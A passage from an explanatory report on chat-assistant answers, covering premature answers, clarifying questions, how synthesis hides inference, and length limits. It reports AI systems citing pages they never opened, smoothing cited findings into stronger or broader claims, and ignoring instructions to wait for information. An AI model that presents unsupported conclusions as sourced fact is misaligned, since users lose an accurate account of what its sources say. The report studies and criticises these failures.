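| Pictures, 11 open models (Teja and colleagues) | 38.8 | 45.8 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 40.3 |
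| Pictures, Gemini 3.7 Flash (Teja and colleagues) | 86.5 | 82.9 | 82.8 | 83.7 | 85.7 |

The open models were still least accurate when they answered in the first fifth of the conversation, but they did nearly as badly in the last fifth. In the text conditions, accuracy rose from 34% on the first attempt to 51% on the sixth, then fell to 26% by the tenth. Teja and colleagues suggest that a model still undecided near the end has usually failed to put the scene together. Conversations varied in length, so the later attempts probably also come from different questions. Timing made little difference for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and revealing the question in pieces lowered its accuracy only from 86.2% to 83.5%.

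Their results on length are also mixed. When the information arrived over several messages, the shortest replies were the most accurate, as in the 2025 study, but medium-length replies did best when it arrived all at once. Some extra words may be useful reasoning when a model has all the information, and mostly hedging when it doesn't. A general length penalty in training would discourage both the reasoning and the hedging.

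### Making the model wait

An obvious remedy is to tell the model to wait to answer until it has enough information. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1,035 written medical cases, each split into pieces. In one version, the model received the diagnostic question, the possible answers and this instruction first, and could revise its answer as more of the case arrived. In the other, the question came only at the end.

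The models often did not follow the instruction. More than 55% of first answers came within the first two turns. Med42-70B, a model trained for medicine, answered before seeing any clinical information in 99.9% of cases. GPT-5 mini did so in 5.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 3.7%. The table gives accuracy on the largest set of cases.

| Model | Whole case at once | Question first: first answer | Question first: final answer | Question last |
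|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 95.5% | 76.5% | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| o4-mini | 95.3% | 76.3% | 93.6% | 94.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.1% | 87.7% | 93.2% | 91.2% |
| Med42-70B | 86.3% | 38.5% | 68.3% | 79.0% |

Fang and colleagues conclude that answering too early is the main reason for the loss of accuracy. This fits the models' first answers, but the stronger models had corrected most of their mistakes by the end, and holding back the question barely improved their final accuracy. Only weaker models such as Med42-70B still had much lower final accuracy when they saw the question first. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also sometimes waited too long. It never gave an answer in 21.7% of cases, and its accuracy in the question-first version excludes those cases.

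Strong models may recover more easily here than in the database tasks because changing a diagnosis only requires picking another option from a list, not fixing an old query. Recovery also depends on the user supplying the rest of the case, and a chat user who gets a confident answer after two messages may not send a third. With GPT-5 mini, a user who always stopped at the first answer would get a wrong diagnosis in 23.5% of cases, compared with 5.2% for a user who supplied the whole case.

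Some information, such as laboratory results, is especially likely to prompt an answer. Fang and colleagues varied where these results appeared in ten-turn medical cases. When the results came second, GPT-5 mini gave its first answer right after them in 75% of cases, compared with 14% when they came fifth and 8% when they came last. The drop is partly because the model had often answered before the later results arrived. Early results also prompted answers in specialties such as dermatology, where the diagnosis depends less on them, and more of those answers were wrong.

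All of these experiments test models, either with a program simulating the user or with no user at all, so they don't show how an early answer affects a person's own thinking. Someone who hasn't yet chosen between the coast and the cities might stop considering the coast once they see a plan for Lisbon and Porto. Measuring this effect would require an experiment in which some people write down what they want before seeing a plan and others do so afterwards.

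### Knowing what to ask

Waiting helps only if the missing information arrives, and in an ordinary chat the model usually has to ask for it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, tested this with problems that lacked a known number of facts. In one logic problem, anyone who is plain and proud is smart, and the model has to find out whether Alice is smart by asking about her other traits.

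The models almost always detected that facts were missing, but they underestimated how many. When a problem lacked two facts, they guessed too low about four times as often as too high. They had even more trouble choosing the right facts. No model picked exactly the right set in more than 40% of problems with two facts missing, or in more than 20% with three missing. The models could solve the problems once they had the facts, so their weakness was in working out what to ask for. A travel assistant with the same weakness might ask about the budget but not the dates, then write the plan anyway.

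Huang and colleagues also tried a stricter form of waiting, in which a program rejected any answer that came before the model had asked as many questions as there were missing facts. This rule ensures that the model asks enough questions, but not that they are the right ones. Telling models how many facts were missing only modestly improved their choice of which facts to ask about. However, a poor first question did little harm if the next one was useful. For 12 of 14 models, those conversations ended with sufficient information nearly as often (within 5 percentage points) as conversations that began with a good question.

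The number of questions is a poor guide to their value. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, includes 38 simulated consultations in which the user reveals important details gradually. Across the 13 models tested, success had almost no correlation with the number of rounds (0.07) but a strong one with how well aimed and logically ordered the questions were (0.87). More capable models probably ask better questions and make better use of the replies, so the 0.87 correlation may overstate the effect of good questions alone.

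A model can also ask for clarification and still get the answer wrong, which wastes the user's effort in replying. In one set of results in *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026), a Qwen model chose the right action, such as whether to ask for clarification, 94% of the time, but its final answer was right only 34% of the time. On ambiguous questions, the figures were 76% and 16%.

### When a question is worth the effort

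Clarifying questions take effort too. The user has to read them, think and type a reply, sometimes about things they haven't decided. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) cites Zhang and Choi's principle that a question is useful only when its expected benefit outweighs the burden of the extra exchange.

For reading time alone, this is easy to work out. Let p be the chance that the model's assumption is wrong, L the time a user loses by reading an answer based on it, and q the time needed to read and answer a question. Asking saves time on average if

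p × L > q

A 600-word plan takes about 150 seconds to read. If a clarifying question takes 15 seconds, asking it saves time on average whenever the assumption has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. Guesses can easily be wrong more often than that. When Huang and colleagues gave a Qwen model only the opening information about medical cases, it chose the wrong option in 31% to 42% of them, depending on the set of cases, compared with 9% to 14% when it had all the information.

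The balance changes if the answer is short. A 40-word sketch of a trip takes 10 seconds to read, so a 15-second question can't save reading time even if the sketch is certain to be wrong. The traveller would see "a week in July, with a car" and correct it. Clarifying questions are therefore worth asking partly because answers are long. This calculation leaves out assumptions that the user never notices, which can do far more harm than two and a half minutes of wasted reading. The traveller might, for example, book a hotel in that village.

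Asking several questions in one message spares the user some back-and-forth, but it may produce worse questions. Huang and colleagues found that models often gathered more of the necessary information when they spread the same number of questions over several turns. One reply can change what is worth asking next, so a traveller who says they're going in February doesn't need a question about beaches. But each round requires another message from the user, and results from Chen and colleagues suggest that extra discussion can itself make the model's final answer worse.

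For the trip to Portugal, one message asking about dates and budget is probably worth the traveller's time, since either answer could change most of the plan. The assistant can ask about window seats once there is a flight to book.

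## How synthesis hides the difference between evidence and inference

When a chat assistant answers from sources, some of its sentences repeat what the sources contain and others are its own conclusions. Synthesis combines several pieces of information into one account, which can leave the reader unable to tell the repeated information from the conclusions, even when the request is complete and the documents are good.

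### Two questions about one company

Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026), in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, illustrate the problem with a quarterly report from an invented company, Acme Corporation, that contains the words "Total revenue reached $847.2 million". They asked four commercial AI systems for Acme's revenue in that quarter. One gave only the figure, another quoted it with the surrounding words, and a third rounded it to "over $847 million". The fourth wrote that revenue was US$847.2 million, which assumes that the user meant total revenue. A reader can check any of these answers against one line of the report.

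No single line in Acme's report answers the question "Is Acme doing well?" A system has to choose criteria, decide which parts of the report count as evidence and turn them into a judgement. It might rely on revenue growth, or on the company's own descriptions of itself, such as "strong performance". Most tests for made-up content check only whether a source supports an answer, so "$847.2 million" and "Yes, Acme is doing well" could both pass, even though the second is a judgement.

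Sarkar and colleagues want to replace this yes-or-no test with a set of support relations, the ways a source can support a statement. They haven't settled on a final list. The table applies their main candidates to Acme, and its last three statements are invented.

| Support relation | Statement | What the reader has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | "Total revenue reached $847.2 million" | The words are in the report |
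| Paraphrase | Revenue was US$847.2 million | The new wording means the same |
| Deduction | Revenue was above $800 million | The conclusion must follow |
| Deduction with an added assumption | Acme is a large company | The assumption about what counts as large is reasonable |
| Generalisation | Acme's revenue grows steadily | The quarters in the report are typical |

One of their starting points is the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, which divides an argument into parts. Suppose the report also shows that revenue rose by 12% in a year. A full argument that Acme is doing well might then go as follows:

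- Claim: Acme is doing well.
- Grounds: its revenue rose by 12% in a year.
- Warrant, the step from grounds to claim: a company whose sales grow that fast is usually healthy.
- Qualifier: probably, judging by sales alone.
- Rebuttal: unless its costs rose faster.

A chat answer is more likely to say "Acme is doing well, with revenue up 12%" and link to the report than to lay out the full argument. It gives the claim and the evidence but leaves out the rest, including the assumption that higher revenue means Acme is doing well. A reader who follows the link will find the 12% and may accept the whole sentence because the figure is right. But the assumption is the part most open to dispute, since Acme could be selling more at a loss, and neither the answer nor the report states it.

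### One voice and one citation

Quotation marks are the only common sign in prose that a statement comes straight from a source. Without them, readers can't tell from the prose alone whether a statement is a paraphrase or a judgement, or whether a summary is faithful or distorted. In *Thinking Through Signs*, de Souza, Barbosa and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems to summarise three academic papers at a quarter of their original length. Given a plain request, two systems cut the papers to about 12% without mentioning the extra cut.

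A summary can also shift a paper's emphasis even if every sentence in it is true. In one paper, words such as "responsible" and "responsibility" occurred 17% as often as words beginning with "trust". In one of the summaries, they occurred 60% as often, enough to make responsibility look like the paper's main subject.

Citations help less than they seem to, because a link at the end of a sentence doesn't show how much of the sentence it covers. The link may not even lead to the passage the model used. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) describes work by van Dort and Heuss on what happens inside a model when it cites. They found that the decision to attach a citation was separable from whether the cited passage was the source of the statement.

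Some systems cite pages they haven't opened. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, found that GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited in its research reports and relied on search snippets, typically about 585 characters long, for the rest. Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. A snippet may contain a study's main finding, but it is unlikely to include the paragraph on the study's limits.

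### Lost qualifiers

Even a model that has the whole text may leave the limits out. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific abstracts and articles they summarised. They looked for three changes that make a finding broader:

- a statement about a certain number of people becomes one about a whole category, as when "75% of the patients improved" turns into "patients improve";
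- the past tense becomes the present, so that a result from one sample sounds like a standing fact;
- a description becomes a recommendation, as when "patients benefited from the therapy" turns into "doctors should offer the therapy".

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one of these broad conclusions, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. When the prompt told the model to avoid inaccuracies, the number rose to 80. Claude models stayed closest to the originals. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries of medical articles with summaries that experts had written for doctors. The AI summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad conclusion.

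A broad conclusion may still be correct. Peters and Chin-Yee measured how far the summaries departed from the originals, not whether the evidence justified the broader statements. People who ask for a summary may prefer to hear what a finding means for them. But a reader who sees only "statins reduce the risk of heart attacks" can't tell whether the researchers wrote that or the model removed a condition.

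Wording affects how people read a finding. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 432 people one-sentence conclusions from psychology and medicine, written in the present tense with no qualifier, in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "the study suggests". Participants rated how widely each conclusion applied on a five-point scale, from only the people studied to everyone. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek answered the same questions. Across the ratings from both people and models, the past tense lowered the score by 0.36 points and hedging lowered it by 0.30.

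Laypeople read the unqualified sentences more broadly than experts did, by about a third of a point compared with psychologists and half a point compared with biomedical researchers. They also responded less to a change of tense than psychologists did. Lay readers may therefore be less likely to notice when a scientist uses the past tense to limit a claim, and they probably need the limit spelled out.

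Peters and colleagues also asked which wording would best report a significant result of medium size. 64% of people chose "This study suggests", and only 6% chose the unqualified present tense. ChatGPT-5 chose the unqualified version 52% of the time, and one of its explanations was that hedging "can dilute the message". The models' ratings fit the pattern in the summaries, but they don't explain how the models write.

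### Stronger conclusions in current research reports

The summaries in the 2025 study came from models that companies have since replaced. Singha Roy and colleagues tested seven newer systems that search the web or a document collection and write long reports with citations. They looked for "smoothing", in which a conclusion has some support but is stronger or broader than the cited documents allow.

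The method starts by extracting a report's main conclusions. One AI agent then searches the cited documents for evidence that supports each conclusion, and a second searches for evidence that limits or contradicts it. After grouping the evidence by topic, an AI judge scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. The table gives results for 63 to 65 reports per system on one set of research questions.

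| System | Conclusions scoring 3 or more | Conclusions scoring 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| QUEST | 55.2% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| DR Tulu | 61.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% |

Singha Roy and colleagues treat a conclusion with a score of 3 as materially misleading. The exact percentages are uncertain, because a human annotator scored only 62% of the conclusions that the judge had rated 3 or higher as high as that. The differences between systems are large enough that the worst is probably still well behind the best.

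Systems blurred the difference between evidence and inference in three recurring ways. First, they combined separate findings into a conclusion that none of the findings supported. One report described three techniques that each reduce the computation needed to run a model, then concluded that using them together would keep the model fast at any size, although no cited study had combined them. Second, they omitted the conditions under which a result held. Third, they made results sound final, such as by claiming that a method "fundamentally resolves" a problem it only reduces. These problems seemed more common when a system was asked which of two approaches was more promising, perhaps because it dropped qualifications to justify a choice.

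Gemini wrote the longest reports and smoothed the most, but among reports by the same system, length correlated only weakly with smoothing (0.12).

### From testimony to advice

Sources can also be people describing their own experiences. Reddit Answers, the discussion site's AI search feature, finds relevant discussions and writes a single answer with linked quotations from some of the comments. For *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) turned posts from 20 communities, on subjects such as money, health and relationships, into 10,000 short questions. They submitted each question to Reddit Answers three times and collected the 30,000 answers and the discussions behind them, which contained 14.68 million comments.

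For 1,000 of the questions, they compared the wording of the quoted comments with that of the answers. They also had GPT-5 answer the same questions using a web search.

| Share of words | Quoted comments | Reddit Answers | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I", "me", "my" and similar | 3.3% | 0.06% | 0.9% |
| Past-tense wording | 2.7% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Causal wording | 1.9% | 2.4% | 2.8% |
| Hedging | 4.0% | 4.7% | 4.1% |
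| Certainty | 1.5% | 1.3% | 0.9% |

Goyal and colleagues conclude that synthesis turns testimony into advice. For instance, the hypothetical comment "I disputed the charge and had my money back in six weeks" might become "Dispute the charge. Refunds take about six weeks", which makes one person's experience look like a rule.

The fall in first-person words doesn't prove this by itself. "One commenter got a refund" has no "I" but is still plainly testimony, and the linked quotations show readers that real people are behind the answer. The fall in past-tense wording is better evidence, because an account of someone's experience would normally stay in the past tense. The answers also contained slightly more hedging than the comments and fewer words of certainty, so they seem to have kept the caution without the wording that showed where the advice came from.

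Some personal accounts are left out when sources are selected, before the answer is written. In an audit by Goyal and colleagues, a one-standard-deviation increase in personal, experience-based style was associated with 21% lower odds of selection among comments in the same discussion. Comments with a score of zero or below made up 5.1% of all comments but only 0.5% of those selected, so an answer can suggest more agreement than the discussion contained. The sources also changed between runs. For questions from smaller communities, two runs of the same question used identical sources only about a quarter of the time. The audit studied answers rather than readers, so it does not show whether people mistake one person's experience for general advice.

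Synthesis can also add causal claims that the sources don't make. Suppose Acme's report mentions a factory that opened in April and a rise in revenue by June. "The new factory lifted revenue" joins these two facts with a cause that the report doesn't give. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) found that models often accept links between true statements that no source establishes. Causal wording was about a fifth more common in Reddit Answers than in the comments it quoted. Some commenters may have expressed the same causes in different words, so this count doesn't show how many causes the synthesis added.

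### The work of checking

To check a synthesis, a reader first has to split its sentences into claims. Goyal and colleagues give the example of a sentence that advises someone to call their provider because a charge may be reversible and other users have disputed theirs successfully. It contains three claims, and each could be right or wrong independently of the others. The reader then has to find the source of each claim and judge whether the inference from source to claim is sound.

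Checking whether sources support a synthesized claim is hard even for software. Goyal and colleagues used two automatic checkers to compare 2,000 claims from Reddit Answers with the comments in the retrieved discussions. One flagged 28.8% of the claims as unsupported and the other flagged 11.0%, but both flagged only 8.7%. When a claim paraphrases several comments at once, it may be unclear what would count as support.

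Checking the claims in a 600-word answer takes far longer than the two and a half minutes needed to read it. If the answer contains 20 claims and each needs a minute to trace and judge, checking them all takes 20 minutes. If correct labels marked 15 of the claims as close paraphrases and 5 as inferences, a reader who trusted the labels could check only the inferences, in 5 minutes.

Checking claims one by one won't reveal what the synthesis left out. Every source a sentence cites may support it while another document in the same list contradicts it. Singha Roy and colleagues used a second agent to look for contrary evidence for this reason. A reader without such a tool would have to search the sources for evidence the answer omits, which would take up most of the time the synthesis saved.

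### Links, labels and instructions

Designers have proposed several ways to reduce this work. Sarkar and colleagues describe an interface, Traceable Texts, that links phrases in an AI summary to the matching phrases in the source, so the reader no longer has to search a whole document for one figure. The links should work best for quotations and paraphrases. A judgement such as "Acme is doing well" has no matching phrase, and linking it to "strong performance" might make it look better founded than it is.

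Another interface, attribution gradients, splits an answer into claims and links each to evidence. It sorts the evidence by whether it supports or contradicts the claim and whether it is first-degree or second-degree. Readers can therefore see contrary evidence, whose omission ordinary citations hide. Sarkar and colleagues don't report how well readers checked claims with either interface, but they cite a study of a related design in which an AI tool displayed its assumptions and analysis plan, and users became better at steering and verifying the work. Links also help only if readers use them, and most participants in the experiment with the invented assistant Theta never clicked on one.

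Labels would show readers which statements to check. Sarkar and colleagues sketch an interface that labels each statement by its relation to the source, such as quotation, paraphrase or deduction, but they haven't built or tested it. They say trained people must be able to apply the labels consistently, and the distinctions must matter to readers. People would probably apply a long list of labels inconsistently, because almost any inference rests on some unstated assumption.

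De Souza and colleagues have a working version for researchers. Their instructions make Claude label passages of a summary. The labels include "reformulation" for content from a single source sentence and "compression" for a passage that merges or omits material from several. The researcher has to approve the compressions, which are riskier. A separate program without AI counts words in the summary and the source, which is how the researchers noticed the shift from trust to responsibility.

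They tried the system on three papers and did not test it on other readers. Claude also wrote the comparison, in which it rated its own labelled summaries above the unlabelled ones but warned that the appearance of rigour might make people overconfident. That risk is real because a model can mislabel its own inference as a reformulation. Sarkar and colleagues note that models' explanations of their own reasoning are unreliable.

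Changing what the model writes may be simpler. Singha Roy and colleagues had two models rewrite their reports after giving them instructions to match their claims to the evidence, the full text of the documents they had cited, or both. The table shows the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more for smoothing.

| Version | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
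| Web search with instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents with instructions | 12% | 25% |

Together, the documents and instructions more than halved the share. This is a better result than Peters and Chin-Yee got by asking for accuracy, perhaps because these instructions named the problem and the models were newer. The improved reports were 30% to 40% longer than the originals, partly because stating conditions and exceptions takes words. The study measured only the text, so it is unknown whether readers of the improved reports reach better conclusions.

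Of these remedies, plain wording such as "the study suggests" has the most direct evidence from readers. The experiment by Peters and colleagues showed that it narrows how people interpret a finding, though only for isolated sentences. In a long report, readers might start to skip the hedges if every line has one.

### A test on 102 articles

Al Kalbani and colleagues tried strict rules and labels on a whole literature review. One of them had already published a review of 102 articles on the Spanish plume, a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. They gave all 102 articles to NotebookLM, Codex (running GPT-5.6 Sol) and Claude Code (running Claude Opus 5), and asked each for a synthesis on ten themes.

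The prompt required a source and page for every claim. It forbade outside knowledge, guessed page numbers and any mention of consensus that the articles didn't demonstrate. Each tool also had to label each statement as a direct finding, an author's interpretation or an inference across articles. Two experts then rated the syntheses from 1 to 5 without knowing which tool had written each one. Reviewer A had led the published review, and Reviewer B had not taken part in it.

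| Tool | Accuracy: A | Accuracy: B | Insight: A | Insight: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotebookLM | 4.2 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Codex | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Claude Code | 4.3 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 2.5 |

Al Kalbani and colleagues conclude that the syntheses were largely accurate but offered little insight. Reviewer B's scores clearly support this. Reviewer A's scores support it less clearly, because Reviewer A gave Claude Code 4.2 for insight, almost as high as its score for accuracy. With only two reviewers and one run of each tool, the ranking is weak evidence of which tool is better.

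Both reviewers independently found the labels unclear. The prompt hadn't defined them, so the two coding agents wrote their own definitions and NotebookLM had none. If two specialists can't tell what "cross-article synthesis inference" means in their own field, an ordinary user is unlikely to. This result counts against the three labels as the prompt presented them, but it doesn't rule out clearer ones with definitions and examples.

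The rules may also have caused some of the dullness. Every rule penalised unsupported statements and none rewarded well-argued interpretation, so a tool's safest option was to report what each article contained. Only the third label left room for reasoning across articles, which is the purpose of a literature review. A system that avoids every inference makes the evidence easy to see but leaves the user to do the synthesis.

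The rules didn't prevent overstatement either. One synthesis claimed "absolute consensus" despite the ban, and all three sounded too confident about where the literature agreed. NotebookLM attributed a sentence to an article when it came from a referee's comment on the manuscript. One synthesis also described the plume as warm and moist, but the original definition describes it as warm, dry air above a moist layer. It took an expert to notice this error, which no citation check would have caught because several of the articles make it too.

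Quotations were easier to check in a table than in the written syntheses, where somebody had to find and check each one by hand. In a separate task, the tools filled in a table with one row per article, including a quotation and its page, so a script could check every quotation against the original. All the quotations from Codex and Claude Code were word for word, while NotebookLM had altered 7 of its 101. The tools did badly where the table required judgement, classing between 40% and 79% of passing mentions of the plume as substantial discussions.

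### When synthesis is worth having

A synthesis has these faults, but the alternative is often to read everything or nothing. If the 102 articles average 6,000 words, they would take about 43 hours to read at an average pace. Claude Code's synthesis has 7,480 words and takes about half an hour. A researcher could spend a full working day checking its main claims and still save most of a working week. With two short sources, a synthesis would save little time, and reading the sources would usually be easier.

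More than half of the 200 abstracts that Peters and Chin-Yee used already contained a broad conclusion, so someone who reads abstracts instead of AI summaries will still encounter some overgeneralisation. A good synthesis can correct for this by setting one study's broad conclusion beside another study's exception.

The stakes matter as much as the number of sources. Someone using an AI summary of forty discussions to choose headphones loses little if it turns one buyer's complaint into a general warning, and would gain nothing from having every sentence labeled as evidence or inference. An investor deciding whether to lend Acme money has good reason to ask what "doing well" means and to read the report. Al Kalbani and colleagues' advice to researchers, to treat an AI synthesis as a list of claims to verify, would also suit the investor.

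## Answers with a limit on length

A shorter answer leaves the reader fewer claims to check, so a limit is the obvious remedy for excess length. A bounded answer stays within a set length or scope. Users, companies and developers can set the limit in several ways, which control different things.

| Way of setting a limit | What it controls | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt, such as "in 60 words or less" | The length the model aims for | The model overshoots or cuts something important |
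| Cap on tokens | The most text the model can produce | The answer stops in mid-sentence |
| Training on stated limits | How reliably the model obeys an instruction | The model obeys a limit too small for a useful answer |
| Verbosity setting | The default level of detail | The same setting gives different lengths for different requests and models |
| Limit on scope, such as one recommendation | The number of steps, options or topics | The answer omits something the user didn't know to ask about |

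### Word limits and token caps

In 2024, chat models often exceeded word limits. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), a paper by researchers at Meta and New York University, tested models on 802 ordinary prompts, each with a maximum word count. The maximum was the length of the shortest answer that three leading models had given to the same prompt without a limit, so every limit was achievable. GPT-4 Turbo exceeded it 49% of the time, GPT-4o 39% and Claude 3 Opus 37%. The much smaller Llama 3 8B exceeded it only 7% of the time, so compliance didn't depend only on general ability.

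The researchers then trained models to obey length limits, using pairs of answers in which people had preferred one to the other. If people preferred a 200-word answer to a 100-word one, that pair produces two new training examples. One adds a limit of 210 words to the prompt, and the 200-word answer remains the preferred one. The other adds a limit between the two lengths, such as 150 words, and the 100-word answer becomes the preferred one because the longer answer exceeds the limit. The model learns to follow whatever limit the user states, whereas a general length penalty pushes it to write less whether or not the user asked for that.

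Models trained this way broke fewer limits. When a user asked for help with handwriting, one of them wrote 12 words under a limit of 20, 31 under a limit of 40, 70 under a limit of 80, and 456 with no limit. The 12-word reply, "Yes, I'd be happy to help you improve your handwriting skills!", contained no advice, while the 31-word reply covered practice, posture and guidelines. Both were within their limits, so a count of broken limits would not show which reply was more useful to the user.

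A model can't exceed a token cap, because the text stops when it reaches the cap. However, the model doesn't plan its answer around the cap, so the cut can fall anywhere, including halfway through a warning. A tight cap could also remove the core answer, which didn't always come first in the responses that Poddar and colleagues studied. A model's built-in maximum is usually far too high to affect readers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has a listed maximum of 128,000 output tokens, which is roughly 96,000 English words, or nearly seven hours of reading.

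### Verbosity settings and developers' guidance

A verbosity setting is a request for a level of detail instead of a number of words. OpenAI offered developers one with GPT-5, and its values are low, medium and high. OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* describes the setting as a hint to the model and gives two examples from GPT-5 mini, with their lengths in tokens.

| Request | Low | Medium | High |
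|---|---|---|---|
| A poem about a boy and his first dog | 560 | 849 | 1,288 |
| A program that sorts a million numbers | 575 | 943 | 2,381 |

From the low setting to the high one, the output token count grew by a factor of 2.3 for the poem and 4.1 for the program, so the setting doesn't correspond to a fixed length or even a fixed ratio. The token counts are also a poor measure of reading time. The poem itself grew about fourfold, from fewer than 200 words to more than 700, while its token count grew much less, which suggests that the counts include hidden reasoning.

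The same verbosity setting can have different effects on different models. According to OpenAI, low verbosity gives proportionally shorter answers on GPT-5.5 than on GPT-5.4. In a forum thread titled *Verbosity Low not working with Reasoning None + GPT 5.1 API*, a user reported that the low setting had no effect on GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off. One complaint is weak evidence, but a company that relies on the setting would be wise to check the length of its answers again whenever it changes models.

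OpenAI's advice has moved away from general requests for brevity. *Using GPT-5.6* warns that "Be concise" can make responses too brief. It recommends using the verbosity setting to control the default level of detail and the prompt to specify what a particular answer must contain. Its sample prompt asks for the conclusion first, then the evidence needed to support it, any material caveat and the next action. The model should trim introductions, repetition, generic reassurance and optional background before anything else. This is more useful than a word limit alone because it tells the model what to cut first, although OpenAI does not report testing the wording on readers.

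In 2024, Anthropic gave Claude 3 a looser instruction in its system prompt, to "give concise responses to very simple questions" and thorough ones to complex questions. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* quotes this prompt and notes that its researchers knew of no systematic evaluation of such instructions.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says GPT-6 Astra tends to give detailed, formatted answers, and suggests prompts that ask for concise paragraphs with few lists. Another of its sample prompts, meant to help the model finish tasks without stopping for approval, forbids "unsolicited warnings" and disclaimers about hypothetical risks. That prompt could do harm in an assistant that answers questions about medicines, where some warnings are necessary even if the user didn't ask for them.

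Limiting an answer's scope helps keep out subtasks the user hadn't raised, which can appear even in a 60-word reply. In the study of finance professionals, this was the kind of disorder most strongly associated with lower grades. "Give one recommendation and the main reason for it" addresses the problem more directly than "be brief", but it doesn't guarantee a short answer, since explaining one step of a tax return might take 400 words.

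### One sentence at a time

Few researchers have tested strict length limits with users. Chen and Gero (2026) did so in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, a study of whether deliberate obstacles would keep people involved in their own writing. Each of 24 participants wrote eight short responses of 50 to 80 words, on topics such as nuclear power and universal basic income, using a different interface each time. One version of the chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, limited every reply to one sentence. Another required prompts of at least 20 words and kept its reply to about half the length of the prompt.

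The table compares these two versions with ordinary ChatGPT and with writing unaided. It shows workload and frustration as differences from ChatGPT, in points on the NASA-TLX questionnaire.

| | ChatGPT | One sentence | Half the prompt | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts sent | 2.1 | 6.0 | 3.4 | – |
| Minutes taken | 3.2 | 5.2–5.4 | 6.6 | 4.5 |
| Workload | 0 | +4.6 | +5.7 | +3.4 |
| Frustration | 0 | +5.8 | +7.6 | +1.7 |
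| Sense of ownership (1–5) | 2.0 | 3.4 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| Recall of own text (0–1) | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.88 |

On average, people took longer and reported more work with a chatbot limited to one-sentence replies than with no chatbot at all. They coped by splitting the task into smaller prompts. One participant asked first for the advantages of nuclear power, then for its disadvantages, ways to overcome the disadvantages and why it mattered for the future. Another asked for a thesis statement, then a first claim, an explanation, evidence and examples. If each reply was 20 words long, six replies would take only half a minute to read, so most of the extra time must have gone on prompting and writing.

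That effort had some benefit. Participants later tried to identify a sentence they had written among three decoys. With ordinary ChatGPT, 63% succeeded, and the reported improvement implies that everyone did with the one-sentence version. They had assembled more of the text themselves with the one-sentence version, which probably explains why they remembered it better. Better recall may be worth two extra minutes to a student, but someone who needs a paragraph for a routine email gains little from remembering it.

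Participants clearly found the one-sentence version frustrating, but Chen and Gero quote no complaint specifically about it. One person said of the half-length version that writing 100 words to get 50 back was "not a good trade-off". Another padded prompts with strings of repeated letters to satisfy the rule, and a third pasted in the model's earlier output.

These results apply when the length limit is too short for the task. Participants needed at least 50 words and the chatbot gave them one sentence, which left the writing to them, as the researchers intended. Somebody who asks whether a wool jumper can go in the washing machine might be happy with one sentence.

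An earlier experiment varied the number of messages instead of their length. In *How Does Conversation Length Impact User's Satisfaction?*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2024) gave 24 people two GPT-4 chatbots in Slack. One answered immediately, and the other first asked three, five or seven follow-up questions. For questions that people like to talk over, such as what to do when feeling lost in life, satisfaction averaged 3.64 out of 5 with an immediate answer and 4.33 after seven follow-ups. For questions like "What is a newsstand?", satisfaction was higher with the immediate answer (4.36) than after seven follow-ups (4.17).

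Only 12 conversations of each kind had seven follow-ups, and crowdworkers who read the conversations saw little difference in quality. Participants' comments are more informative. Several said their preference depended on the question or on how much time they had, and a fixed limit doesn't vary with either.

### Knowing when to be brief

The right length can also change within a conversation. A counsellor may say only "I see" or "that sounds difficult" to keep a client talking, then explain something at length ten minutes later. *When Less Is More* (Qi, 2026) compared human counsellors' dialogues with counselling dialogues written by AI. Very brief replies of this kind made up 4% to 21% of the human counsellors' turns, depending on the dataset, and almost none of the AI-written turns.

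Qi then selected moments at which a human counsellor had replied briefly, and had models write the next reply. GPT-5.4 received 284 such moments in Chinese and 300 in Japanese. One prompt contained only a request for the counsellor's next response. The other included an instruction to prefer a minimal response while the client was still expressing emotions or experiences. Two AI judges scored the replies, with these results for Chinese.

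| | Brief replies | Average length (characters) | Risk of interrupting (0–5) | Quality (maximum 2.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, ordinary prompt | 0% | 132 | 3.62 | 2.23 |
| GPT-5.4, told when to be brief | 97% | 9 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Human counsellors | 100% | 5 | 0.12 | 0.46 |

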